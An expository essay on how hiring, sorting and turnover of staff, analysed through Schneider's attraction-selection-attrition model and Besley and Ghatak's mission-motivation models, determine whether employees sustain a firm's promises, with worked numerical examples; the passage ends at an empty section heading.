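# Attraction, selection and attrition of staff as carriers of a firm's commitments

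## The attraction-selection-attrition model and what it implies for commitments

A firm's commitment is a stated or understood promise to do something costly or to refrain from something profitable. For example, a bank may promise not to share its customers' data, a clothing maker not to use certain factories, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to test a system for dangers before selling it. The wording of a commitment can stay on a company's website for years while the workforce turns over. Once the people who would have objected to a breach have left, and been replaced by people who care less about the matter, managers can break the promise or let it lapse without anyone inside the firm objecting.

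Some employees, called believers here, value a given commitment for its own sake and would give up pay or position to see the firm keep it. How many believers a firm has depends largely on who applies for its jobs, whom it hires and who leaves. Organizational psychologists describe these movements with the attraction-selection-attrition (ASA) model, which the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out in a 1987 article, *The People Make the Place*. Schneider did not have corporate promises in mind, so applying his model to them takes some further reasoning.

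### Schneider's model

The model began with a question from Chris Argyris, a colleague of Schneider's at Yale in the late 1960s. Schneider specialized in personnel selection (the testing and choosing of job applicants), while Argyris and others around him studied whole organizations. Argyris asked him what selection could contribute to the functioning of an organization, and Schneider (1989), in *Professional Autobiography*, traces the 1987 article to that conversation. Selection research mostly predicted how well one person would do in one job. It explained much less about what happens to an organization that keeps hiring the same sort of person.

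In Schneider's model, a founder sets up an organization to reach certain goals, and those goals, together with the founder's own character, determine what the early organization does. Attraction is the process by which people choose where to apply, and they tend to prefer organizations that seem congenial. Selection is the organization's choice among applicants. It narrows the field further because recruiters look for people who suit the goals and resemble existing staff. Attrition is departure by resignation, buyout or dismissal, and people who turn out not to fit leave sooner than the rest.

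The people who stay shape the firm's structure, procedures and culture through the way they work. The next applicants then decide whether that culture appeals to them, so the process reinforces itself. In an earlier paper, *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior* (1982), Schneider had written that "work settings emerge more than they are created". On his account, the organization chart is mostly a product of the people, so managers who try to change an organization by redrawing the chart, as they often do, will change little if the same people stay.

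Decades later, Schneider (2020) made much the same argument in *People Management in Work Organizations*. He observes that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people enter the two occupations, and he attributes the failed merger of Chrysler and Mercedes to the different kinds of people in the two companies. The merger illustrates the argument well but is a poor test of it, because the two carmakers also differed in country, products and price range, any of which could have caused the failure.

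The model's best-known prediction, the homogeneity hypothesis, is that an organization's members grow more alike over time through attraction, selection and attrition. To make this testable, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, specified that people who choose a given organization must differ less among themselves than the whole pool of candidates does. They also pointed out that this can hold whether or not the people match the organization in any obvious way, because a firm may fill up with similar people for reasons unrelated to its stated character. Their experiment, which covered the attraction stage alone, gave only weak support to the separate idea that people choose organizations that match their needs, and the students drawn to its two contrasting organizations were much alike.

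Schneider argued, as Bretz and his co-authors summarize him, that an organization whose members share backgrounds and outlooks loses the ability to respond to outside changes and threats, stagnates, and may eventually fail. Attraction, selection and attrition can therefore keep a firm committed to a mistaken view of its situation as well as to its founder's purpose.

*ASA framework* (1995), an update that Schneider wrote with Harold Goldstein and D. Brent Smith for *Personnel Psychology*, left the cycle unchanged. The three reviewed the evidence for two of the model's claims, that founders and top managers leave a lasting mark and that organizations become relatively homogeneous. They found some indirect support for the claim about founders and judged the evidence for homogeneity to be partly direct. They also widened the claim to cover demographic attributes such as age or sex, which they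 admitted Schneider's earlier writings on psychological attributes had "studiously ignored." In a passage reproduced in *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008), they wrote that they now believed the predictions held equally well for both kinds of attribute.

### Who is there, and what they think

Socialization, the change in people's values or habits after they join, can also change a workforce even when the same people stay. The psychologist Jennifer Chatman combined selection and socialization in one model, which Edwards (2008) describes in a long critical review, *Person-Environment Fit in Organizations*. Selection lets an organization find people whose values already match its own, and socialization shapes the values of those who have joined. Either one raises person-organization fit, the match between a person's values or traits and those of the organization.

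For the number of believers in a firm, the bookkeeping over a year is simple:

believers at the end = believers at the start + believers hired − believers departed + converts − lapsed believers

The ASA model covers hiring and departure, while socialization covers conversion and lapse. Suppose 60 people in a firm of 100 believe in some promise, and an anonymous survey a year later finds only 40 who do. Twenty believers may have resigned and been replaced by people who were indifferent. Or nobody may have left, and 20 people may have come to think the promise was naive. The survey gives the same figure in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record that follows individuals. An outsider who watches only resignations would miss the changes of mind.

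Researchers have long disagreed about how much weight each route deserves. Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer argued in 1978 that people adapt their attitudes to their social setting, so an observer learns more from the setting than from the person. Schneider replied in 1982 that the evidence for this came almost exclusively from laboratory experiments. Outside the laboratory, people choose situations they like and leave ones they dislike, but an experiment that randomly assigns people to situations removes that behaviour. The objection shows that such experiments cannot rule out self-selection, but it leaves open how strongly people adapt once they have taken a job.

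The two routes also interact. Schneider remarked in the same paper that the setting to which a newcomer adapts consists mostly of other people. When believers leave a team, the next recruit has fewer of them to learn from, so a change in who is present can later change what the others think.

### From personality to promises

The ASA model suggests that staff will keep sustaining a commitment if it affects who applies, if the firm screens for it in hiring, and if the people who stay share it. Each of these conditions can fail on its own.

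A promise affects who applies only if outsiders can see it and applicants differ in how much they care about it. It will not draw anyone in particular if every competitor makes the same promise, or if applicants care far more about salary or the prestige of the work. A promise unknown outside the firm can still bind it, but will not attract new staff who care about the promise to replace those who leave.

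Screening is more demanding than it may seem. According to research by Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School, cited in Schneider's 2020 paper, about 60 percent of hires happen without any formal test of ability, job knowledge or aptitude, let alone personality. If employers often don't test whether a candidate can do the job, few are likely to test whether the candidate would give up a bonus to protect a promise. Interviewers may notice such things informally, but an applicant who wants the job has every reason to express enthusiasm for whatever the company has posted on its website, and can easily do so without meaning it.

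The people who stay matter because the process Schneider's model describes can weaken a commitment as easily as sustain it. If a firm begins to neglect a promise, the employees who believe in it have the most reason to leave. Each departure leaves a staff that minds the neglect a little less, and the firm's new reputation attracts applicants who mind it even less. This can happen without any manager intending it. Believers may also stay and try to change the firm from within, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice. Schneider's model does little to explain when people choose to do that.

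General enthusiasm among staff is not a reliable sign that these conditions hold. A mission-motivated employee gains satisfaction from the organization's purpose as well as from pay, and economists such as Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak have analyzed how this affects wages. Such an employee need not believe in any particular promise. A nurse devoted to her patients may have no view on her hospital's pledge not to sue them over unpaid bills. An AI researcher may be thrilled by the goal of building more capable systems and regard a promised round of safety tests as a delay.

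Fit is no more reliable a guide to whether someone cares about a firm's promises. Under the psychologist Amy Kristof's 1996 definition, quoted by Arthur, Bell and colleagues in a review of studies of fit in hiring, a person fits an organization if the two share fundamental characteristics, if one provides what the other needs, or both. Someone who gets a high salary and absorbing problems from a firm fits it very well on the second ground, and may do so for a whole career without caring about any of its promises.

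All of this is inference, because Schneider wrote about personality, interests and the goals of organizations, and did not claim that the cycle preserves specific promises. In the 2020 paper he does tell senior managers never to go back on a promise and to find out what their employees think the company has promised, but he means promises to the staff, about matters such as fair treatment. Separate evidence is needed on whether staff will defend a promise made to customers or to the public.

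There is reason to expect the cycle to sort people less strongly by their convictions about a firm's promises than by their personality. Jackson and Chung write that people sort one another by what they can see, such as age, sex or occupation, and often treat these as clues to less visible traits. A colleague's conviction about a promise may stay hidden until keeping it becomes difficult. They describe a 2002 study by David Harrison and colleagues, which found that visible differences affected how teams functioned at first, but that differences in attitude mattered more as members spent time together. If convictions work the same way, a fast-growing firm could hire many people before anyone knew whether they believed in its promises.

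Conviction is also hard to measure. The questionnaire that Chatman recommended for testing her model asks people how important or how desirable they find a given value in an employer. Edwards objects that it blends importance and desirability, which are different things. Neither would be enough to identify a believer, because the definition depends on what the person would give up. Most employees will agree that honesty with customers is both important and desirable, and they can do so without giving anything up. Edwards concludes that most theories of this kind fall well short of the usual criteria for a strong theory, and that the recent ones are no stronger than those from decades before.

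Another difficulty is drawing conclusions about a firm from the people in it. Early in his career, Schneider studied the working climate of parish priests with his Yale colleague Tim Hall, and realized that they were collecting individual priests' perceptions in order to say something about the Archdiocese. He never solved this problem in that project, but he kept thinking about it. The problem is harder with commitments, because a handful of people usually decide whether to keep or break a promise. Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued in 1984 that the make-up of the top management team has important consequences for an organization's strategy. A firm might employ hundreds of people who believe in a promise and still drop it because none of the five who make the decision do, or keep it for years because two of them do.

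Staff are only one of the things that can hold a firm to its commitments. Written rules, contracts, the terms of its ownership and the law can also do so, and any of these may preserve a commitment even when nobody at the firm believes in it. If a commitment depends only on the staff's belief in it, the firm may break it even when many of them believe.

Schneider warned in a 1982 paper that self-selection narrows the range of people in any one organization, so statistical studies within it will detect little effect of their differences. In a firm where nearly everyone cares about a promise, a researcher would find almost no link between how much individual employees care about it and whether they act on it, even if their shared conviction was the reason the firm kept the promise. To see that effect, the researcher has to compare organizations or follow one as its people come and go.

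## Evidence on whether organizations fill with similar people

Psychologists have tested the homogeneity hypothesis by comparing organizations and by following employees over the years. Most measured personality. Adults' personalities change slowly, so if people in a firm have similar personalities, it is more likely that similar people joined and stayed than that the firm changed them. Values and convictions change more easily, so the results are harder to apply to commitments.

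### Differences between firms

The largest early test supported Schneider's model. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator scores of about 13,000 managers from 142 organizations in a broad range of US industries. This questionnaire places people on four scales: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Average scores differed between organizations by more than chance would explain, even after the researchers allowed for differences between industries. A manager's organization accounted for 24 percent of the variance in the scores, or 16 percent after allowing for industry, according to *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* (D'Amato and Michaelides, 2021), which repeated the test in Europe.

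Variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. If 24 percent of it lies between organizations, the other 76 percent lies between colleagues in the same organization. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For a single trait, the standard deviation inside a typical firm would be about 87 percent of that among all the managers. So even with this favourable result, managers in the same firm are only a little more alike than managers in general.

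### Why different averages are not enough

A difference between firms' averages does not show that the people within each firm are alike. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) makes this objection to most of the earlier research. To illustrate, suppose a researcher asks five employees in each of four firms how much they care about a promise not to sell customers' data, and scores the answers from 0 to 100.

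| Firm | Scores of the five employees | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 |
| B | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 |
| C | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 50 |
| D | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 60 |

The averages of firms A and B are 10 points apart, and so are those of firms C and D. But employees within A and within B disagree widely, while nearly all in C give one answer and nearly all in D give another. The difference between the two firms therefore makes up about 3 percent of the variance if the researcher pools A with B, and about 93 percent if she pools C with D.

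With five people in each firm, the gap between A and B could easily be chance, but with 200 in each and the same spread of scores, it would be statistically significant. A researcher who looked only at significance might then report that firms fill with similar people, although A and B have not. A researcher who compared only averages could also miss real similarity. If the staff of C's closest competitor also all scored about 50, the averages would not differ, even though each firm's staff was nearly unanimous.

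Bradley-Geist and Landis (2012), in *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations*, directly measured agreement within each firm, using data on 1,103 managers from 25 organizations and 17 occupations. Their results generally supported the hypothesis that organizations fill with similar people, though D'Amato and Michaelides note that managers were not alike on one of the four Myers-Briggs scales.

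D'Amato and Michaelides studied 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 European countries, all of whom took the questionnaire before a leadership course. A manager's organization accounted for 0.3 to 4.1 percent of the variance, depending on the scale, while differences between individuals accounted for more than 92 percent on every scale. The researchers also report the share of organizations whose managers agreed to a statistically significant degree, which ranged from 10 percent on judging or perceiving to 39 percent on thinking or feeling.

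The same test came out positive for 56 to 68 percent of countries, and the researchers conclude that managers are more alike within a country than within an organization. Their other figures give little support to this conclusion. Their agreement index is 1 if everyone in a group has the same score, and 0 if the scores are spread as widely as they would be if every point on the scale were equally common. For sensing or intuition, the index averaged 0.57 within both organizations and countries, and on the other three scales the averages differed by 0.04 or less. The sample had about 90 managers per country but fewer than 17 per organization, and modest agreement is easier to establish in a larger group.

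The index also makes the members of any group look more alike than they are, as D'Amato and Michaelides acknowledge. Managers' scores are not spread evenly over the scale, so even managers picked at random will seem to agree somewhat. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives an index for all 2,745 managers of about 0.53 on sensing or intuition and 0.62 on thinking or feeling. The averages within organizations were 0.57 and 0.66, so managers with the same employer were barely more alike than managers from anywhere in the sample.

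It is unclear why organization accounted for 24 percent of the variance in the American study and at most about 4 percent on any scale in the European one. Managers in the two regions may differ, but the studies also used different methods. The American figure describes the four scales jointly, and the European researchers used a statistical model that gives less weight to organizations with only a few managers in the sample. They suggest reanalysing the American data with that model, which would show how much of the gap is due to method.

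### How colleagues come to be alike

A survey of current staff cannot show whether colleagues became alike through attraction, selection or attrition, so researchers have to study each process separately. The earliest attempts to do this found very little.

In the experiment on attraction by Bretz and colleagues, 211 students took a test of 14 psychological needs, such as the needs for achievement, order and companionship. They then watched videotaped interviews with recruiters from two companies, one that rewarded individual performance and one that rewarded contributions to the company as a whole, and accepted a job offer from one of them. Scores on all 14 needs together correctly predicted the choice of 60 percent of the students, which was not reliably better than guessing. Students who chose individual rewards scored slightly higher on the need for achievement (56 against 54), but scores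 on that need were spread about as widely in each group as in the whole sample. The researchers conceded that students with little work experience might not have known what working under either system would be like.

Two of the same researchers, Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, then studied attrition at a multinational oil company. They used the records of 529 managers, professionals and technicians whom the company had hired between 1964 and 1966 and tested on ten personality traits early in their employment. Over the next 15 years all but 174 left, mostly by choice. Neither the average nor the spread of scores changed significantly on any trait, although those who stayed should have been more alike than the original group if misfits leave. The largest shift was in the average score for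 cooperativeness and tolerance, which rose from 21.7 to 22.6.

Bretz and Dreher calculated that they could have detected an effect that explained only 1 percent of the variance, but they counted the people who stayed several times over, which overstated the study's sensitivity. They would still very likely have detected a strong effect. But these employees had all chosen to apply to the company and been hired, so any narrowing at those stages had already happened.

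A smaller study had mixed results. Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, compared 87 managers in one bookstore chain by length of service. Managers with more than five years' service had half the variance in judging or perceiving of those with less than 18 months, but their variance in extraversion or introversion was more than 50% larger. Neither difference was statistically significant in this small sample. Denton suggests that a shop manager can get good results whether or not she is outgoing, so nothing pushes extraverts or introverts out. If he is right, attrition narrows only those characteristics that affect how well a person does in the job. It may therefore not narrow belief in a promise until keeping the promise interferes with the work.

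Oh and colleagues tested the processes separately by following employees over time. According to *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, an article from the Fox School of Business, where three of the researchers taught, they tracked staff at a manufacturer, a bank and a drug maker in South Korea. They measured the Big Five traits (extraversion, conscientiousness, openness to experience, agreeableness and neuroticism). As attraction, selection and attrition took place, the standard deviation of some traits fell, most clearly that of extraversion. This meant the employees of each company were becoming more alike, as Schneider had predicted.

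Selection contributed most to this growing similarity within companies, while attraction contributed most to the differences between them. One possible reason is that recruiters at different companies favour some of the same qualities. If all three companies preferred outgoing candidates, each would end up with a narrower range of people without becoming different from the others. But applicants choose between a bank and a drug maker, so different people arrive at each. Three companies in one country are a small basis for a general rule, but the result fits the oil company's records, in which the people who left were much like those who stayed. It also fits a 2005 study by Jerel Slaughter and colleagues, cited by D'Amato and Michaelides, which found that people who passed an organization's first screening differed in personality from the wider group it attracted.

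### Firms and occupations

Some of the likeness among colleagues comes from their occupation rather than their employer. Engineers resemble other engineers, so a firm full of engineers will look homogeneous even if it hired them at random from the profession. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues (2009), in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, studied 6,582 people in eight organizations and eight occupations. They found some likeness within organizations, but more within occupations. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998), in *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, studied 681 people in five organizations and, according to D'Amato and Michaelides, also found that occupation had the larger effect.

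The most detailed study of how this happens, *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025), used a German national survey that measured the Big Five traits of thousands of working people in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. For each pair of people, the researchers added up the differences between their answers to 15 questions, giving a distance from 0 (identical answers) to 90 (opposite answers to every question). They also scored the distance between occupations from 0 (the same occupation) to 4 (occupations in different major groups).

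In 2005 the average distance between two people in the survey was 23.43, compared with 22.83 for two people in the same occupation. This difference of 0.6 on a 90-point scale is all the similarity within occupations that the researchers had to explain. They looked for each process in turn, but had to treat attraction and selection as one because the survey recorded the jobs people took, not the ones they applied for.

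- **Attraction and selection.** People with more similar personalities went on to join more similar occupations. Between 2005 and 2009, two people whose personalities were 10 points further apart joined occupations that were, on average, 0.015 further apart on the scale of 0 to 4.
- **Attrition.** People who left an occupation had been slightly less like those who stayed than the stayers were like one another. The average distances were 22.90 and 22.85 for 2005 to 2009, and 22.83 and 22.48 for 2013 to 2017.
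- **Socialization.** People who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike. After allowing for how similar they had been in 2005, two people in the same occupation were about 0.45 points closer in 2009 than two people in different major groups.

All three effects appeared in every period, and Rossetti and colleagues describe them as small. The evidence for attrition is less certain than its significance tests suggest, because the tests treated about a million pairs as separate observations when they came from fewer than 11,000 people. If even personality changes a little with the job, as the socialization finding suggests, then similarity among long-serving colleagues in other studies of this kind is not proof that the firm or the occupation selected them for it.

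If occupation sorts people more strongly than employer does, a firm's engineers probably resemble its competitors' engineers more than they resemble its own sales staff. A firm that replaces departing engineers with other engineers may therefore keep much the same mix of personalities. The number who believe in the firm's promises could still change, because members of a profession can disagree about a promise that only one firm has made.

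### Likeness in values

Bretz and Dreher concluded from their results that researchers should study attitudes, values and interests instead of personality. They reasoned that sorting should be easiest to find on dimensions that describe both people and organizations. For example, a company and an applicant can both value innovation, and each can see whether the other does. A personality trait such as cheerfulness makes less sense as a description of a company.

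Studies of values give more encouraging results. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (Giberson, Resick and Dickson, 2005) examined 467 employees and the chief executives of 32 organizations, and found that people within an organization tended to be alike in both values and personality. Leaders' characteristics were also related to those of their staff, which fits Schneider's claim that founders and top managers shape their organizations. However, this link could arise because leaders hire people like themselves, because employees adopt their leader's values, or because boards choose leaders who suit the existing staff.

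In 1991, Charles O'Reilly, Jennifer Chatman and David Caldwell studied how well employees' values match their organization's. Their study and Chatman's other work did much to establish this line of research. According to D'Amato and Michaelides' summary, the researchers compared newcomers' values with what existing staff saw as the organization's values, such as innovativeness, supportiveness and decisiveness. A closer match predicted better performance and a higher chance of staying. The match also improved over time as people's values changed, so the similarity did not come only from who joined and who left.

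Rein De Cooman and colleagues (2009) followed the work values of employees and their organizations over two years to test socialization against attraction, selection and attrition. According to D'Amato and Michaelides, they found signs of both. The values of employees and organizations grew closer after people joined, and employees who had seen a poor match at the start were more likely to leave. Both changes would have raised the average match between staff and organization.

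According to Denton, Cheri Ostroff and Teresa Rothausen found in 1997 that longer-serving staff had preferences that better matched the climate of their workplace, on six of nine measures. Their comparison does not show whether misfits had left or those who stayed had adapted.

### From traits and values to commitments

D'Amato and Michaelides expected a study of values to give much the same results as their study of personality, but they did not test this. The results could differ in either direction. A firm's commitment is the sort of dimension that Bretz and Dreher recommended, since the firm has made the promise and an applicant can decide whether to care about it. Sorting by commitment could be stronger than the tiny effects on personality suggest, at least if the promise is well known. But the values in these studies are very broad, and an employee can share them without believing in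 any particular promise.

The homogeneity hypothesis is also about how much people vary, while the survival of a commitment depends more on how many people hold it strongly. Denton makes a similar point about customer service: customers don't benefit from a shop's employees being alike if they are all disagreeable. Suppose that in the four invented firms, only people who score 80 or more would give up pay to see the promise kept. Firm A then has one such person, firm B has two, and firm D has none, even though D has the same average as B and its staff agree on almost everything.

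To study commitments, a researcher needs to know whether firms that make a promise employ more people who strongly believe in it than other firms do. The studies of personality don't measure this. They do show that organizations can differ in the people they employ while each still employs a wide mix, so a firm could have more believers than its competitors and still have plenty of staff who don't care. Oh and colleagues traced the differences between firms mainly to attraction. If convictions follow the same pattern as personality, the number of believers in a firm will depend heavily on who applies.

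## How a mission substitutes for pay

Even a firm interested only in profit has reason to hire people who care about what they produce, because they may work harder than others for the same pay, or as hard for less. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) puts this idea into a small mathematical model, which can be used to calculate what a firm loses when its workers stop caring.

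Besley and Ghatak define a mission as the attributes of a project that make people value its success beyond the money they get from it. These attributes may lie in what an organization does, how it does it or who runs it. Besley and Ghatak mostly had schools, hospitals and public agencies in mind, but they also mention the Body Shop, a for-profit cosmetics company that publicly condemned animal testing. By this definition, a promise of that kind can be part of a mission.

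### The model

In the model, a firm needs a worker to carry out a project, which either succeeds or fails. Success is worth π to the firm and failure is worth nothing. The worker chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability of success, so an effort of 0.6 gives the project a 60 percent chance of succeeding. The worker's disutility from effort is e²/2, so each extra bit of effort is more unpleasant than the last.

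The firm cannot observe effort, only whether the project succeeded. It therefore offers a fixed wage, w, and a bonus, b, which it pays only after a success. A worker who cares about the mission also gets a non-monetary payoff, θ, if the project succeeds. For a worker who cares only about money, θ is zero. The worker's expected payoff is

w + e(b + θ) − e²/2

and she maximizes it by choosing e = b + θ. An increase in θ therefore raises effort exactly as much as an equal increase in the bonus, and it costs the firm nothing.

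If the firm could pay as little as it liked, it could promise the worker the whole value of a success and charge her a fee for the job. She would then supply π + θ, the effort that is best for the two of them together. But Besley and Ghatak assume that she has no savings and must receive a minimum wage whatever happens, so the firm can neither charge her a fee nor fine her for failure. A larger bonus makes success more likely but gives her more of the proceeds. The firm therefore sets the fixed wage at the minimum and stops raising the bonus well short of π.

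The firm's expected profit is (π − b)(b + θ) − w, which is highest when

b = (π − θ)/2

The bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the firm, π, and what it is worth to the worker, θ. At that bonus, effort is (π + θ)/2 and profit is (π + θ)²/4 − w.

These formulas hold only if π is at least as large as θ and the worker has no better offer. If θ is larger than π, the firm pays no bonus and relies on her enthusiasm. If she has a better offer, worth u, the firm must raise the bonus to √(2(u − w)) − θ, which makes its own contract worth as much to her.

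### A worked example

Suppose that success is worth 0.8 to the firm, that θ is 0.4 for a worker who shares the mission, and that the minimum wage is zero. The firm pays this matched worker a bonus of 0.2 and she exerts an effort of 0.6, while an indifferent worker gets a bonus of 0.4 and exerts an effort of 0.4. The firm's expected profit is 0.36 with the matched worker and 0.16 with the indifferent one. The matched worker is also better off, with a payoff of 0.18 against 0.08, because she values the result.

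These numbers break the paper's assumption that π and θ add up to less than 1. The assumption ensures that the probability of success cannot exceed 100 percent under any contract. Effort in the example stays well below that limit, so the formulas still apply.

If organizations differ mainly in how well their workers match the mission, those that pay the largest bonuses will get the least effort. A larger bonus would still make any one worker try harder, but the organizations that need large bonuses are the ones whose workers don't care about the mission. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals do. There are other possible explanations. Ghatak (2026) points out in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents* that bonuses for measurable work can draw effort away from work that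 is hard to measure. A nonprofit hospital that wanted good patient care might therefore avoid large bonuses even if its managers cared only about money.

Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, tested this more directly with an experiment during the 2012 US presidential election. They randomly assigned students to prepare campaign letters for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Students who worked for their own party's candidate completed 72 percent more letters than students who did not. An extra payment of 50 cents or a dollar per letter raised output by 13 percent among the matched students and by 86 percent among the mismatched ones. The model predicts a larger percentage gain for mismatched students because the same bonus adds proportionally more to a smaller effort.

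Mismatched students also produced 43 percent less than students without strong preferences. The 2005 model cannot produce this result because θ is never below zero. If a firm's staff come to think its new course is wrong, it may get less effort from them than from people who never cared.

The experiments in *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* support only part of the theory. Having a mission raised effort, and principals who did not care about the mission took advantage of this by offering lower piece rates. But people worked no harder for a mission matched to their preferences than for one chosen at random. Matching may matter most when some people oppose the mission. The missions in these experiments involved donations, which few people object to, whereas many of Carpenter and Gong's students wanted the other candidate to win.

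### What a broken promise costs

Suppose the firm abandons a promise that its matched workers cared about, and θ falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The firm has to raise the bonus from 0.2 to 0.35, and effort still falls from 0.6 to 0.45. If the firm gains nothing from breaking the promise, its profit falls by 44 percent.

Firms usually break promises because they expect to gain, which in the model means a higher π. The table shows the result for gains of different sizes.

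| | π | θ | Bonus | Effort | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Promise broken, no gain | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Promise broken, π up by 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Promise broken, π up by 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Promise broken, π up by 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Profit depends only on the sum of π and θ, so breaking the promise raises profit if π, the value of a success, rises by more than θ falls. Here π has to rise by more than 0.3, or nearly 40 percent. Any rise would be enough if all the workers were indifferent, and a rise of about 0.04 would be enough if one worker in ten were matched and the rest indifferent.

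The cost of a breach also depends on what other jobs the workers could get. Suppose other employers offer every worker a job worth 0.245. The firm must then pay enough to match that offer, and every worker supplies an effort of 0.7. A matched worker accepts a bonus of 0.3 while the firm keeps its promise but demands 0.6 after the firm breaks it. If π stays the same, the breach reduces profit from 0.35 to 0.14. This loss is larger than the one in the table and comes entirely from higher pay. The rise in π needed to offset the breach is still 0.3, because each increase in π is also worth more when staff work harder.

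In the last row of the table, the workers are better off too, because the larger bonus more than makes up for the lost mission. The model assumes that enough money can make up for acting against any conviction, so it cannot describe an employee who would not go along with a breach for any sum. It also leaves out the people to whom the firm made the promise, except where the firm or its workers care about them.

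The model fits some promises better than others, because θ is a payoff from success. An employee who wants a bank to keep its customers' data private probably wants this whether or not the bank's new app succeeds. This may make her willing to work there for less, but it gives her no reason to work harder on the app. If she has no better offer, the bank could break the promise and she would stay and work just as hard. Breaking a promise of this kind therefore hurts the firm only if the employees who believe in it have good enough alternatives to leave.

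In the 2005 paper, the profit-oriented firms have no mission. In *The Evolution of Motivation* (2023), Besley and Ghatak let a profit-maximizing firm decide whether to pay for one, for example by giving up animal testing. The firm again pays smaller bonuses when it has a mission, but it adopts one only if the extra effort and the savings on bonuses cover the cost. In a model by Antonio Cabrales and Esther Hauk, firms likewise invest in purpose only to the extent that it raises profits. A commitment made on this basis will last only as long as it is profitable.

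### Sorting by mission

So far we have taken the pairing of firm and worker as given. To find out who would work where if they could choose, Besley and Ghatak look for stable matches, in which no firm and worker could both do better by leaving their current partners and contracting with each other.

Two firms with different missions might each employ a worker who prefers the other firm's mission. If θ is 0.1 for both workers, each firm makes a profit of 0.20 and each worker gets a payoff of 0.10. If the workers changed places, θ would be 0.4, each firm's profit would rise to 0.36 and each worker's payoff would rise to 0.18. Either firm can therefore make the other's worker an offer that benefits them both, so the original arrangement will not last.

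A firm without a mission cannot easily outbid a firm with one for a worker who believes in that mission. If its projects are also worth 0.8, it earns 0.16 from any worker, because even a believer has no special reason to care whether its projects succeed. The firm whose mission she shares earns 0.36 from her, so it can afford to offer her more. Besley and Ghatak prove that in every stable arrangement, firms employ workers of their own type. Believers gather where the mission suits them, as in Schneider's account of attraction, although here they do so because both sides gain.

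The proof assumes that everyone can see what everyone else cares about, that all workers are equally able, and that there are as many believers in each mission as there are jobs for them. The first assumption is the hardest to meet in practice, but believers' low bonus partly solves the problem. An indifferent worker who posed as a believer would get a bonus of 0.2, and his payoff would be 0.02 instead of 0.08. Believers have more reason to lie, because one who posed as indifferent would get a bonus of 0.4 for work she wanted to do anyway.

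According to Carpenter and Gong, a laboratory study by Sebastian Fehrler and Michael Kosfeld found that motivated workers put in more effort only when firms could screen them by offering less attractive pay. A high fixed salary would weaken this screening, because applicants indifferent to the mission could collect it while doing very little.

Sorting also depends on how well other firms are doing. When profit-oriented firms compete for scarce workers, Besley and Ghatak have to assume that π + θ at the mission-driven firm is at least the value of a success at its profit-oriented rivals. In the example, π + θ is 1.2. If an industry boom raised the value of a success at the rivals above 1.2, they could hire the believers away even if the mission-driven firm had kept every promise.

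### Resistance to change

Besley and Ghatak warn that matching can make an organization conservative. A firm whose workers care only about money will adopt any change that raises π, but a firm with matched workers will turn down a financially sound change if it lowers θ by more than it raises π. They suggest that this is why people so often complain that public bureaucracies resist innovation, and that the same may be true of religious organizations and advocacy groups.

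This is the same calculation that led the firm to keep its promise in the example. The 0.3 that a firm stands to lose could reflect its workers' attachment to a promise to customers, or to a teaching method that no longer works. Staff can therefore make it expensive to drop a bad habit as well as to break a good promise. Schneider feared that like-minded organizations would fail to notice the need for change, but the firm in Besley and Ghatak's model sees the opportunity and finds it too costly to take.

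A firm may also compromise with its workers on the mission. Besley and Ghatak place missions on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent school curricula from secular to strongly religious. Suppose that the firm's ideal is 0 and the worker's is 0.6, and that each loses half the square of the distance between its ideal and the actual mission. π would be 0.8 at the firm's ideal, and θ would be 0.4 at the worker's. If the firm insists on 0, θ is 0.22 and profit is 0.26. If it moves halfway, to 0.3, π falls to 0.755 but θ rises to 0.355, and profit rises to 0.31.

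The firm makes this compromise only if it can write the mission into the contract. Otherwise, according to the paper, it will hire the worker and then choose the mission it likes best, whatever she believes. The firm would be better off if it could commit to a mission before hiring her.

The workers' resistance may not last. When a new leader changes an organization's mission, Besley and Ghatak expect morale to decline at first and then recover as the staff changes to suit the new mission. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote that one way to change an organization is to recruit professionals whose values suit the change. In the example, a breach that raised π from 0.8 to 1.0 did not pay, because the firm made only 0.30 with disappointed workers. It would make 0.49 if it could replace them with people as keen on the new course as the old staff had been on the old one.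 Believers' effort and pay can therefore protect a promise only while they are slow or expensive to replace.

### Hidden breaches and empty claims

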